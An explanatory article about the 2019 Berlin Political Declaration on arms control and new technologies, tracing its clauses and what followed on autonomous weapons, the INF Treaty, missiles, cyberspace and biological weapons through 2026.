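# The 2019 Berlin Political Declaration on Arms Control and New Technologies

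## What the three foreign ministers declared in Berlin

The 2019 Berlin Political Declaration is a short statement on arms control and new military technology. Foreign ministers Heiko Maas of Germany, Stef Blok of the Netherlands and Margot Wallström of Sweden issued it on 15 March 2019 at "2019. Capturing Technology. Rethinking Arms Control", a conference at the German Foreign Office in Berlin. They warned that existing weapons agreements were eroding, urged Russia to comply with one of them, and pledged to work together to strengthen the others. The declaration was not legally binding.

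Some sources wrongly list Finland as a fourth signatory. A Reuters story from the day of the declaration, carried by the Cyprus Mail as *World must keep lethal weapons under human control, Germany says* (2019), lists Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. The journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein also counted three ministers in *Regulating new military technologies* (2019). The error probably stems from November 2020, when Finland and the Czech Republic joined the original three countries in a separate initiative at a second Berlin conference with the same name.

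### The conference and the failing treaty

Maas had announced the 2019 conference on 18 January in Moscow, after talks with the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov. According to Interfax's *Germany proposes arms control conference involving Russia, U.S., China, others*, he wanted to start discussing a new "arms control architecture" that would include China and other countries as well as Russia and the United States. DW (2019) reported that about 450 experts, politicians and diplomats attended. The calendar of IFSH (2019), a peace research institute in Hamburg, dates the conference to 14–15 March, but the ministers gave their speeches and issued the declaration on the 15th.

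Arms control means agreeing on limits, rules or transparency measures for weapons to reduce the risk and harm of war. It is broader than disarmament, in which states give weapons up. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, lists restrictions on the types and numbers of weapons a state may develop or deploy, on the targets and missions it may use them for, and on sales of weapons and know-how. Channels of communication also count as arms control, because a government that can see what its rival is doing has less reason to assume the worst.

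In his opening address, published as *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas at the conference* (2019), Maas rejected the idea that arms control has no place in tense times. He argued that arms control regimes had always begun when rivals realised that they could contain their competition and protect their shared interests. DGAP (2019), a foreign-policy institute in Berlin, described arms control as a central pillar of Germany's security policy, one that politicians since Willy Brandt had praised as a German success. It also thought that the mainstream German understanding of arms control had fallen behind new ways of fighting.

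The agreement closest to collapse was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. It banned nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A speaker in a European Parliament (2019) debate that February recalled that the two sides had destroyed some 3,000 missiles under the treaty and inspected each other's sites to verify this. The United States and NATO maintained that a new Russian missile, the 9M729, broke the range limit, but Russia denied it. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, to take effect in August.

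The conference's other subject was weapons for which hardly any agreed rules existed. Stephanie Liechtenstein named four areas of discussion: biotechnology, cyber weapons, new missile technology and autonomous weapons, which attack targets without human intervention. The organisers wrote cautiously, in a description that the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace quoted, that new weapons "may call into question the effectiveness of existing arms control arrangements" and that there "might be a need" to adapt those arrangements. Maas told the audience more bluntly that rules had almost always come too late. He gave the example of poison gas, which states prohibited in 1925, after it had killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War.

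### What a political declaration commits a state to

A political declaration is a public statement of intent by governments. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, and if one breaks it, the others have a legal complaint. Governments do not ratify political declarations and break no law by ignoring them. The Netherlands, for example, could have done nothing after March 2019 without violating any duty under the Berlin declaration.

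A non-binding text can still be detailed enough for outsiders to see whether governments have kept their word. In 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on military artificial intelligence, which AP (2023) described as "non-legally binding guidelines" that set out best practices. The 57 member states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) have agreed confidence-building measures for cyberspace that are politically but not legally binding. How much the Berlin declaration requires of governments therefore depends on its wording as well as its legal status.

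Governments keep to political declarations mostly to avoid embarrassment at home or among allies. Blok reported on the conference to the Dutch parliament in a letter that the lower house published (Tweede Kamer, 2019). He wrote that in Berlin he had drawn attention to the problems new technologies pose for arms control and had stressed that international agreements on them were desirable. Members of parliament could return to a statement like that later, but it gave them little to judge him by.

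Press coverage from that month mentions another "non-binding declaration", which is easy to confuse with this one. Mary Wareham, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, urged Germany to push for a treaty on autonomous weapons instead of a declaration. She was criticizing a German position in the UN talks in Geneva. Wareham (2020) explained in *Report on Activities* that German diplomats had proposed "lesser measures such as a political declaration" in those talks, hoping to broker agreement among the major powers. Her objection that anything short of a ban treaty would be insufficient would also apply to the Berlin text, but she did not direct it at that text.

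### The text, clause by clause

Jaura (2019) reproduced much of the declaration in *Germany Backs UN Chief in Countering Autonomous Weapons*, an article for the news agency IDN. The excerpts contain a passage on the state of arms control, the call on Russia, five points about technology and weapons, and the pledge to work together. Only the call on Russia comes close to specifying an action, who should carry it out, a deadline and a test of success, the four details that make a promise easiest to check.

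The ministers said they were deeply worried about the worsening security environment and the erosion of conventional and nuclear agreements, but this statement does not commit anyone to anything. Maas's speech suggests some of the reasons for their concern. Besides the INF Treaty, he named New START, which limited the long-range nuclear arsenals of Russia and the United States and was due to expire in early 2021.

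The ministers then urged Russia to return to "complete and verifiable compliance" with the INF Treaty before August, so that the treaty could survive. This was the most specific request in the declaration. It named a country, an action and a deadline, and the treaty's limits provided a standard for judging compliance, although the ministers did not explain who would verify it. The request applied only to Russia, which had no part in the declaration, and required nothing of the three governments that issued it.

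The appeal was also one-sided, addressing only Russia, unlike other European appeals. Members of the European Parliament had called on both Russia and the United States to settle their accusations against each other, and had suggested forums including the treaty's own Special Verification Commission. The Berlin passage matched NATO's view of who was at fault, though Sweden was not then a member of the alliance. Maas did not expect the appeal to work. The same morning he called the treaty's prospects "bleak", partly because neither Moscow nor Washington still wanted to be constrained while China, North Korea, India and Pakistan built up their missiles. On 2 August the NATO secretary general announced that the treaty had ceased to exist (Stoltenberg, *Press point*, 2019).

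The five points on technology open with the words "The time to act is now", but the ministers called for study rather than any particular rule. They found it of the utmost importance to analyse the good and bad effects of new technologies, and to "identify the need for further regulation and new arms control arrangements". This can mean finding out where new rules are needed or whether they are needed at all. The ministers set no date other than "now", and did not say who would write the analysis, whether anyone would publish it, or what would happen if it revealed a gap in the law.

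Some reports made this sound firmer than it was. According to an Associated Press story that Fox News carried, the three countries wanted new agreements in response to the growing strength of China and other states. The passages Jaura reproduced do not mention China, but Maas did in his speech, where he argued that agreements between two powers no longer suit a world with several.

The ministers next saw a need for a shared understanding of how technologically enhanced forces may change the character of warfare, and how that would affect global security. This matters because states that disagree about what a weapon does will struggle to agree on a limit for it, and with some of the new weapons it is hard even to say what to count. Maas asked in his speech what transparency could mean when the dangerous object is a piece of code that anyone can copy and send around the world. But the declaration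 says only that "there is a need" for this understanding. It doesn't make anyone responsible for building it, and the ministers named no forum for the work, so a conference like the one they were attending would be enough to meet it.

The ministers wanted to "intensify cooperation" against the uncontrolled proliferation of both old and new weapons systems, meaning their spread to more states and armed groups. Reuters used this clause to sum up the whole declaration in one sentence. The clause names an action and, loosely, an actor ("we"), but it gives no baseline, so nobody could tell later whether cooperation had intensified. The word "uncontrolled" leaves room for exports that a government has approved. Export policy was contentious in Berlin at the time. DW reported that the German government was torn over new restrictions on exports of autonomous systems, while other EU members were already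 criticising its strict line on arms sales in general.

The ministers also declared that the development and use of all weapons need to be "in full compliance with existing international law". This refers to a real standard, since the law of armed conflict already forbids, for example, attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians. But the clause adds no new duty, because states already had to obey existing law before March 2019, and it sets up no way of checking whether a new weapon complies. Its value, if any, is to deny governments the excuse that a technology is too new for the old rules to apply.

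In the last of the five points, the ministers wanted more dialogue with and among scientists, researchers and industry, to encourage ethical standards for the development of new technologies. They did not say who would draft the standards or whether companies would face consequences for ignoring them. In Germany, a lack of dialogue does not seem to have been the obstacle to a ban on "killer robots", since industry and computer scientists were both urging the government to do more towards one. Wareham's report describes a five-page position paper in which the BDI, the main German industry association, whose members include arms makers such as Rheinmetall, urged the government to work for a treaty banning such weapons. In February 2019 the German Informatics Society, with 20,000 members, had called on the government to be more ambitious in pursuing a ban.

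Jaura noted that the points fit the recommendations of a study on biological weapons and emerging technologies that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) presented at the conference. The study recommended that national governments monitor scientific developments more systematically, and that the private sector strengthen its self-regulation and compliance standards. The ministers' points were a little less specific and did not divide these tasks between governments and the private sector.

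The three governments came closest to a promise about their own conduct when they pledged to work together to strengthen "existing biological, chemical, conventional and nuclear arms control ..." and so reinforce the rules-based international order. The pledge is clear about who will act and in which fields, but it lists no measures, sets no date and does not describe what a strengthened arrangement would look like. It is also limited to existing arrangements. New ones appear only in the point about analysis, as something the ministers had yet to identify a need for. Cyberspace, to which Maas devoted a good part of his speech, is not among the four fields.

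### Autonomous weapons and human control

None of the passages that Jaura reproduced mentions autonomous weapons or human control, the principle that people must keep effective influence over a weapon's use of force. The clause on international law covers autonomous weapons only because it covers all weapons. It also differs from a requirement for human control, because a government could argue that a machine that reliably spared civilians would comply with the law even if no person had approved the attack. Supporters of human control reject that conclusion.

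Jaura printed only extracts, however, so the full declaration may mention autonomous weapons. None of the five points, nor the pledge, is specific to them. Later in 2019, the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic grouping that Maas had helped to launch, issued a statement with lethal autonomous weapons in its title. The Alliance called on states to help develop a "normative and operational framework" for these weapons in the UN talks. Its statement was also non-binding and vague, but it identified a type of weapon and a place to negotiate about it.

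The promises that people tend to remember from 15 March come from Maas's speech. *Germany Seeks Control for New Weapons* (Partan, 2019) summarised the speech for an American arms control magazine without mentioning the declaration. Maas proposed international rules to keep lethal weapons under effective human control, a dialogue on missiles, norms for cyberspace, and a permanent body of experts on biological risks. He said Germany was prepared to forge ahead in these four areas and asked the others in the room for support. He claimed less for the joint declaration, saying that it expressed the three ministers' resolve to put arms control and new technologies on the international agenda.

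## Human control over autonomous weapons

In his speech, Maas went further than the declaration's clause on existing international law. He wanted to "enshrine the principle of effective human control over all lethal weapons systems" internationally, which he called a major step towards a global ban on fully autonomous weapons. He argued that letting machines decide over life and death on the basis of anonymous datasets was an attack on human dignity and on the heart of the German constitution. He also said such machines were open to manipulation and miscalculation, and could set off "flash wars", in which a conflict escalates automatically.

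### What each wording would forbid

The difference matters for a weapon such as a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. A crew might launch one over a battlefield, and its software might classify something as a tank and attack it without human approval.

The declaration's clause would forbid this attack only if the law of armed conflict already did. The crew would need good reason to expect that the munition could tell tanks from civilian vehicles, and that any harm to civilians would not be excessive compared with the military gain. They would also have to take precautions, such as checking the area beforehand. They could probably meet these conditions in a desert with nothing but armoured units, but probably not in a town full of buses and delivery vans. The clause therefore rules out some uses of the munition,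 but a government could go on building and buying it.

Whether Maas's principle permits the attack depends on what "effective" means. If a person must approve each target, the munition may not choose a tank on its own, even in the desert. If the crew only has to set the area, type of target and flight time in advance, the attack is acceptable. The ban that Maas hoped would follow is little clearer, because he spoke of killer robots acting "entirely beyond human control", and an arms maker could argue that a munition with a crew, a mission and a time limit does not fit that description.

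Researchers at SWP, a Berlin institute that advises the German government and parliament, pointed out that Germany had not defined human control. The vagueness was diplomatically useful because governments that disagree about particular weapons can still agree on a principle. But it also meant Germany was asking other states to accept a rule without telling them which weapons it would forbid.

### The Geneva talks and the three camps of 2019

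Maas wanted to make progress through the CCW, the UN convention that restricts particular conventional weapons, such as blinding lasers, in separate protocols. Its expert group has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. All member states can take part, and their diplomats, lawyers and military experts usually meet for a week or two each year to debate definitions and possible rules. The group cannot make law. It reports to the member states, which decide its next steps at their annual meeting or at a larger review conference every five years. A binding rule would probably take the form of a new protocol, which each government could choose to join.

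States take these decisions by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. This favors opponents of a ban, because if the talks fail, there is no new rule, which is the outcome they want. Supporters can also block a text they consider too weak, but they would then get no new rule at all, so they have more reason to compromise.

In 2019 states were divided into roughly three camps. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, counted 28 countries that had called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013. Austria, Brazil and Chile had formally proposed negotiating a treaty to ensure "meaningful human control over the critical functions" of weapons, chiefly selecting and attacking targets.

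France and Germany took a middle position. In a working paper of November 2017, they had proposed a political declaration affirming that humans should make the ultimate decisions about lethal force, followed later by a code of conduct. Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States had indicated in November 2018 that they would not support negotiations on a treaty. According to the Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail, China was developing autonomous weapons but had called for a ban on their use.

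### A promised ban and a proposed declaration

Critics accused the German government of promising a ban and then proposing something weaker. The governing parties had endorsed a ban on fully autonomous weapons in their 2013 and 2018 coalition agreements, Shalal reported in *Germany urged to champion global treaty to ban 'killer robots'*, published by Reuters the week after the conference. Maas had told the UN General Assembly in September 2018 that states should ban such weapons "before it is too late". Yet in Geneva his diplomats were promoting a non-binding text. Human Rights Watch urged Germany to act on its statements by launching treaty negotiations, and the German Greens, then in opposition, made a similar criticism. In an Ipsos poll, 72% of Germans surveyed opposed autonomous weapons and 14% supported them.

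Wareham also proposed avoiding the problem of consensus by negotiating a ban outside the CCW. States had done this for landmines and cluster munitions after the CCW failed to stop the harm they caused. Germany had helped negotiate both treaties and signed them. Wareham argued that they had been "enormously effective without the signature of some major powers". Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her campaign against landmines, told reporters in Berlin on 21 March, "You cannot lead from the rear". The roboticist Noel Sharkey predicted that the rest of Europe would soon follow if Germany supported a ban.

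Germany replied that only a non-binding text could win over the major powers. Shalal gave a similar explanation, citing opposition to a ban from the United States, Russia and China. A treaty without those countries would mostly bind states with no plans to build the weapons. Campaigners were betting that it would still stigmatize the weapons, and that this would restrain governments that had refused to sign.

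The German approach also had a weakness, because a political declaration in the CCW needs consensus, as a treaty does. A declaration would be easier to achieve only if the major powers objected mainly to being legally bound. If they objected to the limits themselves, they would accept only a declaration with hardly any limits.

### The guiding principles of 2019

The expert group met from 25 to 29 March, ten days after the Berlin conference, and agreed on neither a treaty nor the Franco-German declaration. In August it agreed on 11 guiding principles. The Alliance for Multilateralism backed them in its statement of 26 September, and the CCW's member states adopted them in November.

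Most of them concern law and responsibility. The law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States must check whether a new weapon would be legal, and should consider the risks of hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists. States should not describe the machines as if they were people, and their policies should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology.

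The principle closest to Maas's demand concerns "human-machine interaction". This interaction should ensure that a weapon's use complies with international law, but it may take various forms and occur at various stages of the weapon's life. A government could argue that carefully programming the loitering munition before launch is enough interaction. The principles refer to a chain of human command and control, but they do not require a person to approve an attack. In that respect, they are closer to the Berlin declaration's clause on existing law than to what Maas wanted.

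Germany has described the principles as "politically binding". They are binding in a weak sense, because Russia and the United States joined the consensus and other governments can hold them to it. But states adopted the principles mainly to guide the expert group's further work. Much of the list covers what states "should" do or consider, and its firmest requirements largely repeat duties states already had. Governments do not have to report on how they apply the principles, and nobody checks whether they apply them.

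The 11 principles are also hard to credit to the Berlin declaration. The expert group had agreed on ten of them in August 2018, seven months before the conference. The one added in 2019, on human-machine interaction, does touch on Maas's subject, but he had raised that subject in his speech, not in the joint text. The Alliance's statement is similarly hard to credit to the declaration. Maas's role in launching the Alliance is a personal connection to Berlin, but the declaration had not singled out autonomous weapons.

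### From principles to a common text

By 2023 the expert group had become more specific. According to *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Digital Watch's overview of the talks, the group concluded that year that states should limit the types of targets a weapon can attack and the duration and scope of its operations, and should train its operators properly. For example, a crew could restrict a loitering munition to attacking radar stations in a given valley for half an hour.

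In November 2023 the CCW's members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning the contents of a possible agreement, whether or not it would be a treaty. The Netherlands chaired this work from 2024 (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on.

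Some governments meanwhile took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions pass by majority vote and no state has a veto. Resolutions of this kind are not binding. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/241 by 152 votes to 4, asking the secretary-general to gather states' views on autonomous weapons. A year later it adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3 and arranged consultations in New York. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden voted for both resolutions, and Russia voted against both.

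*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft circulated by the expert group in Geneva, would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons against civilians. It would also have barred states from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully, except in minimal numbers for training and developing countermeasures. For other autonomous weapons, the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In a November 2025 working paper, *CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025), 44 states had already described this phrase as an area of growing agreement and said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of an earlier version of the text.

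By 4 September 2026, Automated Decision Research had counted 76 states that supported negotiating on the text. Seventy of them were among the CCW's 128 members, which would have been enough to start negotiations under majority voting.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In the UN transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch called the outcome "a monumental result". The report describes autonomous weapons, requires control and human judgment, and includes measures to reduce risk and provisions on responsibility. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. UNODA's document list shows that a revised draft went out the day before adoption.

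A dispute over wording bears directly on what Maas had asked for. Human Rights Watch (2026) had strongly recommended using "human" with both "judgment" and "control". But according to a separate United Nations transcript, the phrase was "control and human judgment" when Türkiye's delegate commented on the final text. A government could read this as allowing software to exercise some of the control. Türkiye also said for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

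In the discussion of the report, Russia's delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. On that view, Russia could accept the principle Maas proposed and still field the loitering munition as before.

The German argument of 2019 was therefore half right. The major powers did join a consensus on a text without legal force, but several states then played down what it required of them. In March 2026, according to ThePrint, In den Bosch had pointed to the difficulty of securing consensus even on non-binding elements. When he presented the finished report in September, he traced it to the 2023 mandate, the group's earlier work and proposals from member states, but did not mention the Berlin declaration.

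### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members had to decide what to do with the text at their review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Around 100 states wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on the Saturday.

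The conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The conference left open whether the accord would be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called for states to agree on a legally binding instrument by 2026.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), a post on a law professor's blog, quoted the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference. The ministry welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the weapons as "a significant step forward". But Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International described the result as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

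Both descriptions are defensible. The expert group's earlier mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument, and states have now agreed to work on the accord itself. But they have not agreed that it will be binding, and the consensus rule still lets any member veto a decision on that question. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the current UN framework, which is close to what Wareham urged Germany to do in 2019. Neither the Reuters report nor the Associated Press story connects the outcome with the Berlin declaration.

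### Where Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden stand

The three governments that issued the Berlin declaration have since taken a position closer to Maas's speech than to the declaration. In July 2022 they joined Finland, France, Norway and Spain in submitting a working paper to the expert group. The paper proposed outlawing autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating the rest to ensure "appropriate human control". The rolling text later followed this "two-tier" approach.

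The three states have played different parts since then. The Netherlands started a series of international summits on military AI and led the drafting of the September 2026 agreement, which its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). By Automated Decision Research's count, Sweden spoke at least five times in the expert group's March 2026 session, while Germany was not among the 26 most active countries. Before the November conference, seven other states proposed negotiations, as campaigners had wanted Germany to do in 2019. This does not mean that Germany, the Netherlands or Sweden opposed the idea.

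Their 2022 formula would probably not ban the loitering munition, because a crew launches it on a commander's orders and it therefore does not operate completely outside human control or the chain of command. States could keep it, subject to regulation, but whether it could select a tank to attack on its own would still depend on what those states consider "appropriate".

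## Missiles, cyberspace and biological weapons

Maas's other three proposals in Berlin concerned missiles, cyberspace and biotechnology. On these subjects, the joint declaration was specific only about missiles, demanding that Russia return to the INF Treaty. Most of what governments later did in these areas originated in the speech or in work begun before the conference.

### Why the INF demand failed

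The dispute was about one Russian weapon, the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. *Europe Seeks Medium-Range Missile Response* (Liang and Satoh, 2026) gives its estimated range as 2,500 kilometres, five times the treaty's lower limit. Since 2014, the United States had publicly accused Russia of breaching the treaty. Russia in turn accused the United States of breaking it with armed drones, long-range target missiles and missile-defence launchers that could fire banned weapons if converted.

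Inspectors could not settle the matter because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, according to the German federal government's annual disarmament report, *Jahresabrüstungsbericht 2019* (2020). The "verifiable" compliance that the ministers demanded in Berlin would therefore have needed new arrangements for checking. Germany also wanted Russia to destroy the missile, which Russia insisted was legal.

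The ministers also acted late. President Trump had announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, and in December NATO's foreign ministers had given Russia 60 days to comply. Russia let the deadline pass, and the United States then gave notice of withdrawal. The August date in the declaration was when that notice would take effect. In the passages that Jaura reproduced, the ministers offered Russia nothing in return for complying and threatened no new penalty.

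Germany followed up with meetings between Maas and Lavrov in Helsinki on 17 May and at a German-Russian forum on 18 July. NATO also held talks with Russia in July. In *Restoring Confidence in Arms Control*, Maas (2019) admitted that his conversations with Lavrov about the treaty were "not always very enjoyable". On 3 July President Putin signed a law suspending Russia's participation in the treaty, which ended a month later.

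The German Federal Foreign Office's *2019 Disarmament Report* (2020) blamed Russian breaches for the loss of the treaty. Liechtenstein, writing ten days after the conference, traced the wider crisis in arms control to the American withdrawal. These explanations are compatible, because the Russian missile gave the United States its grounds for leaving, and the American withdrawal then freed both countries from the limits. If Maas was right that neither power still wanted those limits, an appeal from three European governments had little chance.

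Missiles of this range are back in Europe. Russian forces fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times between August and October 2025, according to a Ukrainian official cited by Liang and Satoh, and that December Russia stationed a unit with Oreshnik ballistic missiles in Belarus. Germany and Britain are developing a missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres that should enter service in the 2030s, according to ASDNews' *UK and Germany Meet to Advance Deep Precision Strike Missile* (2026). The project is part of a European programme that also includes the Netherlands and Sweden. The INF Treaty never bound these countries, but all three governments behind the Berlin declaration have joined an effort to build missiles of the ranges the treaty covered.

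### The Missile Dialogue Initiative

In his March speech, Maas was also worried about missiles that the INF Treaty had never covered. Armed groups in the Middle East already had short-range missiles, and he found the growing range of Iranian and North Korean missiles disconcerting. Hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre and fly at five times the speed of sound or more, would leave people hardly any time to think before responding. The German government counted 31 states with ballistic missile programmes and about 75 with cruise missiles.

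Few rules applied to all these countries. The main one was the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, whose members promise to announce ballistic missile launches in advance and report on their programmes every year. The code is not legally binding and does not limit how many missiles a country can have. Maas proposed an international dialogue among experts rather than a new treaty to fill the gap. This dialogue became the Missile Dialogue Initiative.

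The initiative is easier to trace to the conference than anything else that followed. The Foreign Office commissioned the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London, to run it. The VCDNP, a disarmament institute in Vienna, described it at the time as a three-year project supported by the Foreign Office.

The first meeting took place in Berlin on 17 and 18 October 2019. Maas (2019), in *Speech by Foreign Minister Heiko Maas*, told the participants he hoped the initiative would become a "clearing house" for ideas and might eventually contribute to a new arms control regime. He promised that they would not meet behind closed doors and that Germany would share their results internationally. He also presented the initiative as part of an agenda he had outlined in March with his Swedish and Dutch colleagues. This seems to give the declaration too much credit,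 since the passages Jaura reproduced do not mention a missile dialogue.

Maas welcomed Chinese, Russian, Indian, Pakistani, European, American and Middle Eastern perspectives at the meeting. The EU sent its special envoy for disarmament, according to the Council of the European Union's *Annual Progress Report on the Implementation of the European Union Strategy* (2020). Several participants came from research institutes. Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, gave the talk *Missiles and stability in Europe* (2019). The European Leadership Network's *ELN at the Missile Dialogue Initiative* (2019) names the former German diplomat Wolfgang Ischinger and the researcher Katarzyna Kubiak as members of the advisory board. By April 2020 the IISS had built a network of about 20 experts from all regions of the world.

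Timothy Wright of the IISS, who was managing the project in May 2022, called it a "Track 1.5 project" (Wright 2022), meaning that it brings officials and outside experts together for talks that are not formal negotiations. This format makes it easier for Russians, Americans and Chinese to take part when their governments are barely speaking, but participants cannot commit their governments to anything.

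The initiative has organised public discussions and published research. *Missiles in Europe after the INF Treaty* (2020), for example, was a talk at one of its online seminars about whether old arms control solutions suit new missile technologies. A more substantial product is the October 2024 report *Evaluating Current Arms-control Proposals*, in which an American, a Russian and a Chinese specialist (Woolf, Sokov and Dai, 2024) each examined a proposal from their own country and commented on the other two.

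The United States proposed a successor to New START that would also cover shorter-range weapons, warheads in storage and new types of Russian weapon. One of these, the Burevestnik, is a nuclear-powered cruise missile that falls outside New START because it does not fly on a ballistic path. Russia wanted any new deal to cover American missile defences and the British and French nuclear forces as well, and refused to negotiate while the United States was supporting Ukraine.

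Russia proposed a moratorium on deploying ground-launched missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres, which came closest to replacing the INF Treaty. But Russia had already deployed the 9M729, and the United States was planning to station comparable missiles in Europe and Asia. In late 2021, NATO members and Russia showed some interest in discussing restrictions, but Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine then pushed NATO members towards acquiring more missiles. China proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another, but according to the report, Russia and the United States were unlikely to seriously consider this.

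None of the three proposals had reached negotiations. The three specialists worked separately and did not reply to one another's comments, so their report is closer to a set of individual opinions than to the "facts you agree upon" that Maas had hoped for in 2019. It is useful because it shows precisely where the governments disagree.

The initiative outlasted its original three years, but whether it is still active in 2026 is unclear. The October 2024 report is the latest work clearly linked to it. The IISS published research on European missiles in November 2025, but Liang and Satoh, who cite that research, do not connect it with the initiative.

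The initiative has produced no arms control agreement, and no government is known to have changed its policy because of it. Germany proposed common criteria for announcing missile launches under the Hague Code, but it did so before the code's annual conference in June 2019, four months before the initiative first met. The Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), which 41 governments including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden issued that August, covers the same subject. But the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of launches, so the overlap is weak evidence of the initiative's influence.

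Woolf and colleagues defend such work on different grounds, arguing that dialogue among experts can shape proposals that become feasible if the political climate improves. This is plausible, but the climate has not improved yet. At the end of 2025 there was little sign of negotiations on any framework that would include China, Russia and the United States, according to SIPRI's *Nuclear disarmament, arms control, non-proliferation and security* (2026).

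### Norms and sanctions in cyberspace

In his March speech, Maas wanted to begin with dangers that no government could welcome, such as cyberattacks on world trade, banks and aviation. He thought states could work from these shared interests towards "universal behavioural norms and standards in cyberspace". He said the UN and the OSCE already had the necessary processes but lacked political will, and he did not ask for a new forum.

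Norms for cyberspace also already existed. Between 2004 and 2017 the UN General Assembly set up five successive groups of government experts on cybersecurity. In 2015 one of them agreed on 11 voluntary norms of state behaviour, including one against intentionally damaging another country's critical infrastructure. Banks and airports normally count as critical infrastructure, so this norm largely covered the attacks Maas described. The OSCE's foreign ministers had endorsed its 16 confidence-building measures in 2016, under German chairmanship.

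The UN talks split in 2018, when the General Assembly set up a new group of 25 experts, proposed by the United States, and a working group open to all member states, proposed by Russia. Both began meeting in 2019, but they were not a response to the Berlin conference, because the General Assembly had created them months before it. Germany had one of the 25 expert seats, and told the open group in September 2019 that international law also applies in cyberspace.

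Maas later listed the EU's cyber sanctions regime as a result of the conference. EU governments adopted it on 17 May 2019, two months after the event. It allows them to freeze the assets of people and organisations responsible for serious cyberattacks launched from outside the EU, and to ban those people from entering the EU. They first used it in July 2020, against six people and three organisations from Russia, China and North Korea. In 2025 they extended its legal framework to May 2028.

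The conference had at most a limited influence on this. EU governments had agreed on a common diplomatic response to cyberattacks in June 2017, and their guidelines of October 2017 included sanctions as one of five types of response. A speech in March 2019 may have helped with the last stage, but the idea was already well advanced.

The sanctions also differ from what Maas had proposed. A universal norm needs support from rival governments, including those whose hackers carry out attacks, while the EU can impose sanctions without their agreement. But it needs good evidence of who carried out an attack, which is hard to get when attackers can route their work through computers in several countries. Participants in Berlin discussed ways of identifying attackers, and the German government supported a project on the problem in 2019. These efforts come closer to a practical contribution than the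 claim about sanctions does.

At the UN, a later open working group agreed in July 2025 to replace the temporary groups with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which was due to start work in 2026. All member states can take part, and they decide by consensus. The norms they discuss there are still voluntary. The forum grew out of the UN's own series of groups and has no clear link to the Berlin declaration.

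### A scientific body for the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. In 2019 it had 183 members but, unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, no organisation to carry out inspections. Negotiations on a system for checking compliance had failed in 2001. Its support unit had three staff.

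*Bio Plus X*, a study that SIPRI presented at the Berlin conference, argued that biological weapons were becoming easier to develop and use because biotechnology was converging with 3D printing, artificial intelligence and robotics. Vincent Boulanin, a SIPRI researcher, told Liechtenstein that laboratory robots could speed up the cycle of designing, building and testing a weapon, while AI could help someone make a pathogen more contagious or more harmful. The study called the Biological Weapons Convention "ill-equipped to comprehensively address these risks".

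The convention's ban covers biological agents whatever their origin or method of production, so a weapon designed with AI is as illegal as an older one. The main weakness was that no one had the permanent job of following the science. If a company began offering a robotic laboratory that customers could operate over the internet, a government could raise this at one of the convention's short expert meetings, or at a review conference, which takes place about every five years. But no standing group of scientists would assess the risk and report its findings to all the members.

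Maas proposed a permanent body to do this job. His proposal went much further than the declaration's general pledge on biological arms control, but he could promise only that Germany would try to create the body, since it could not do so without the other members.

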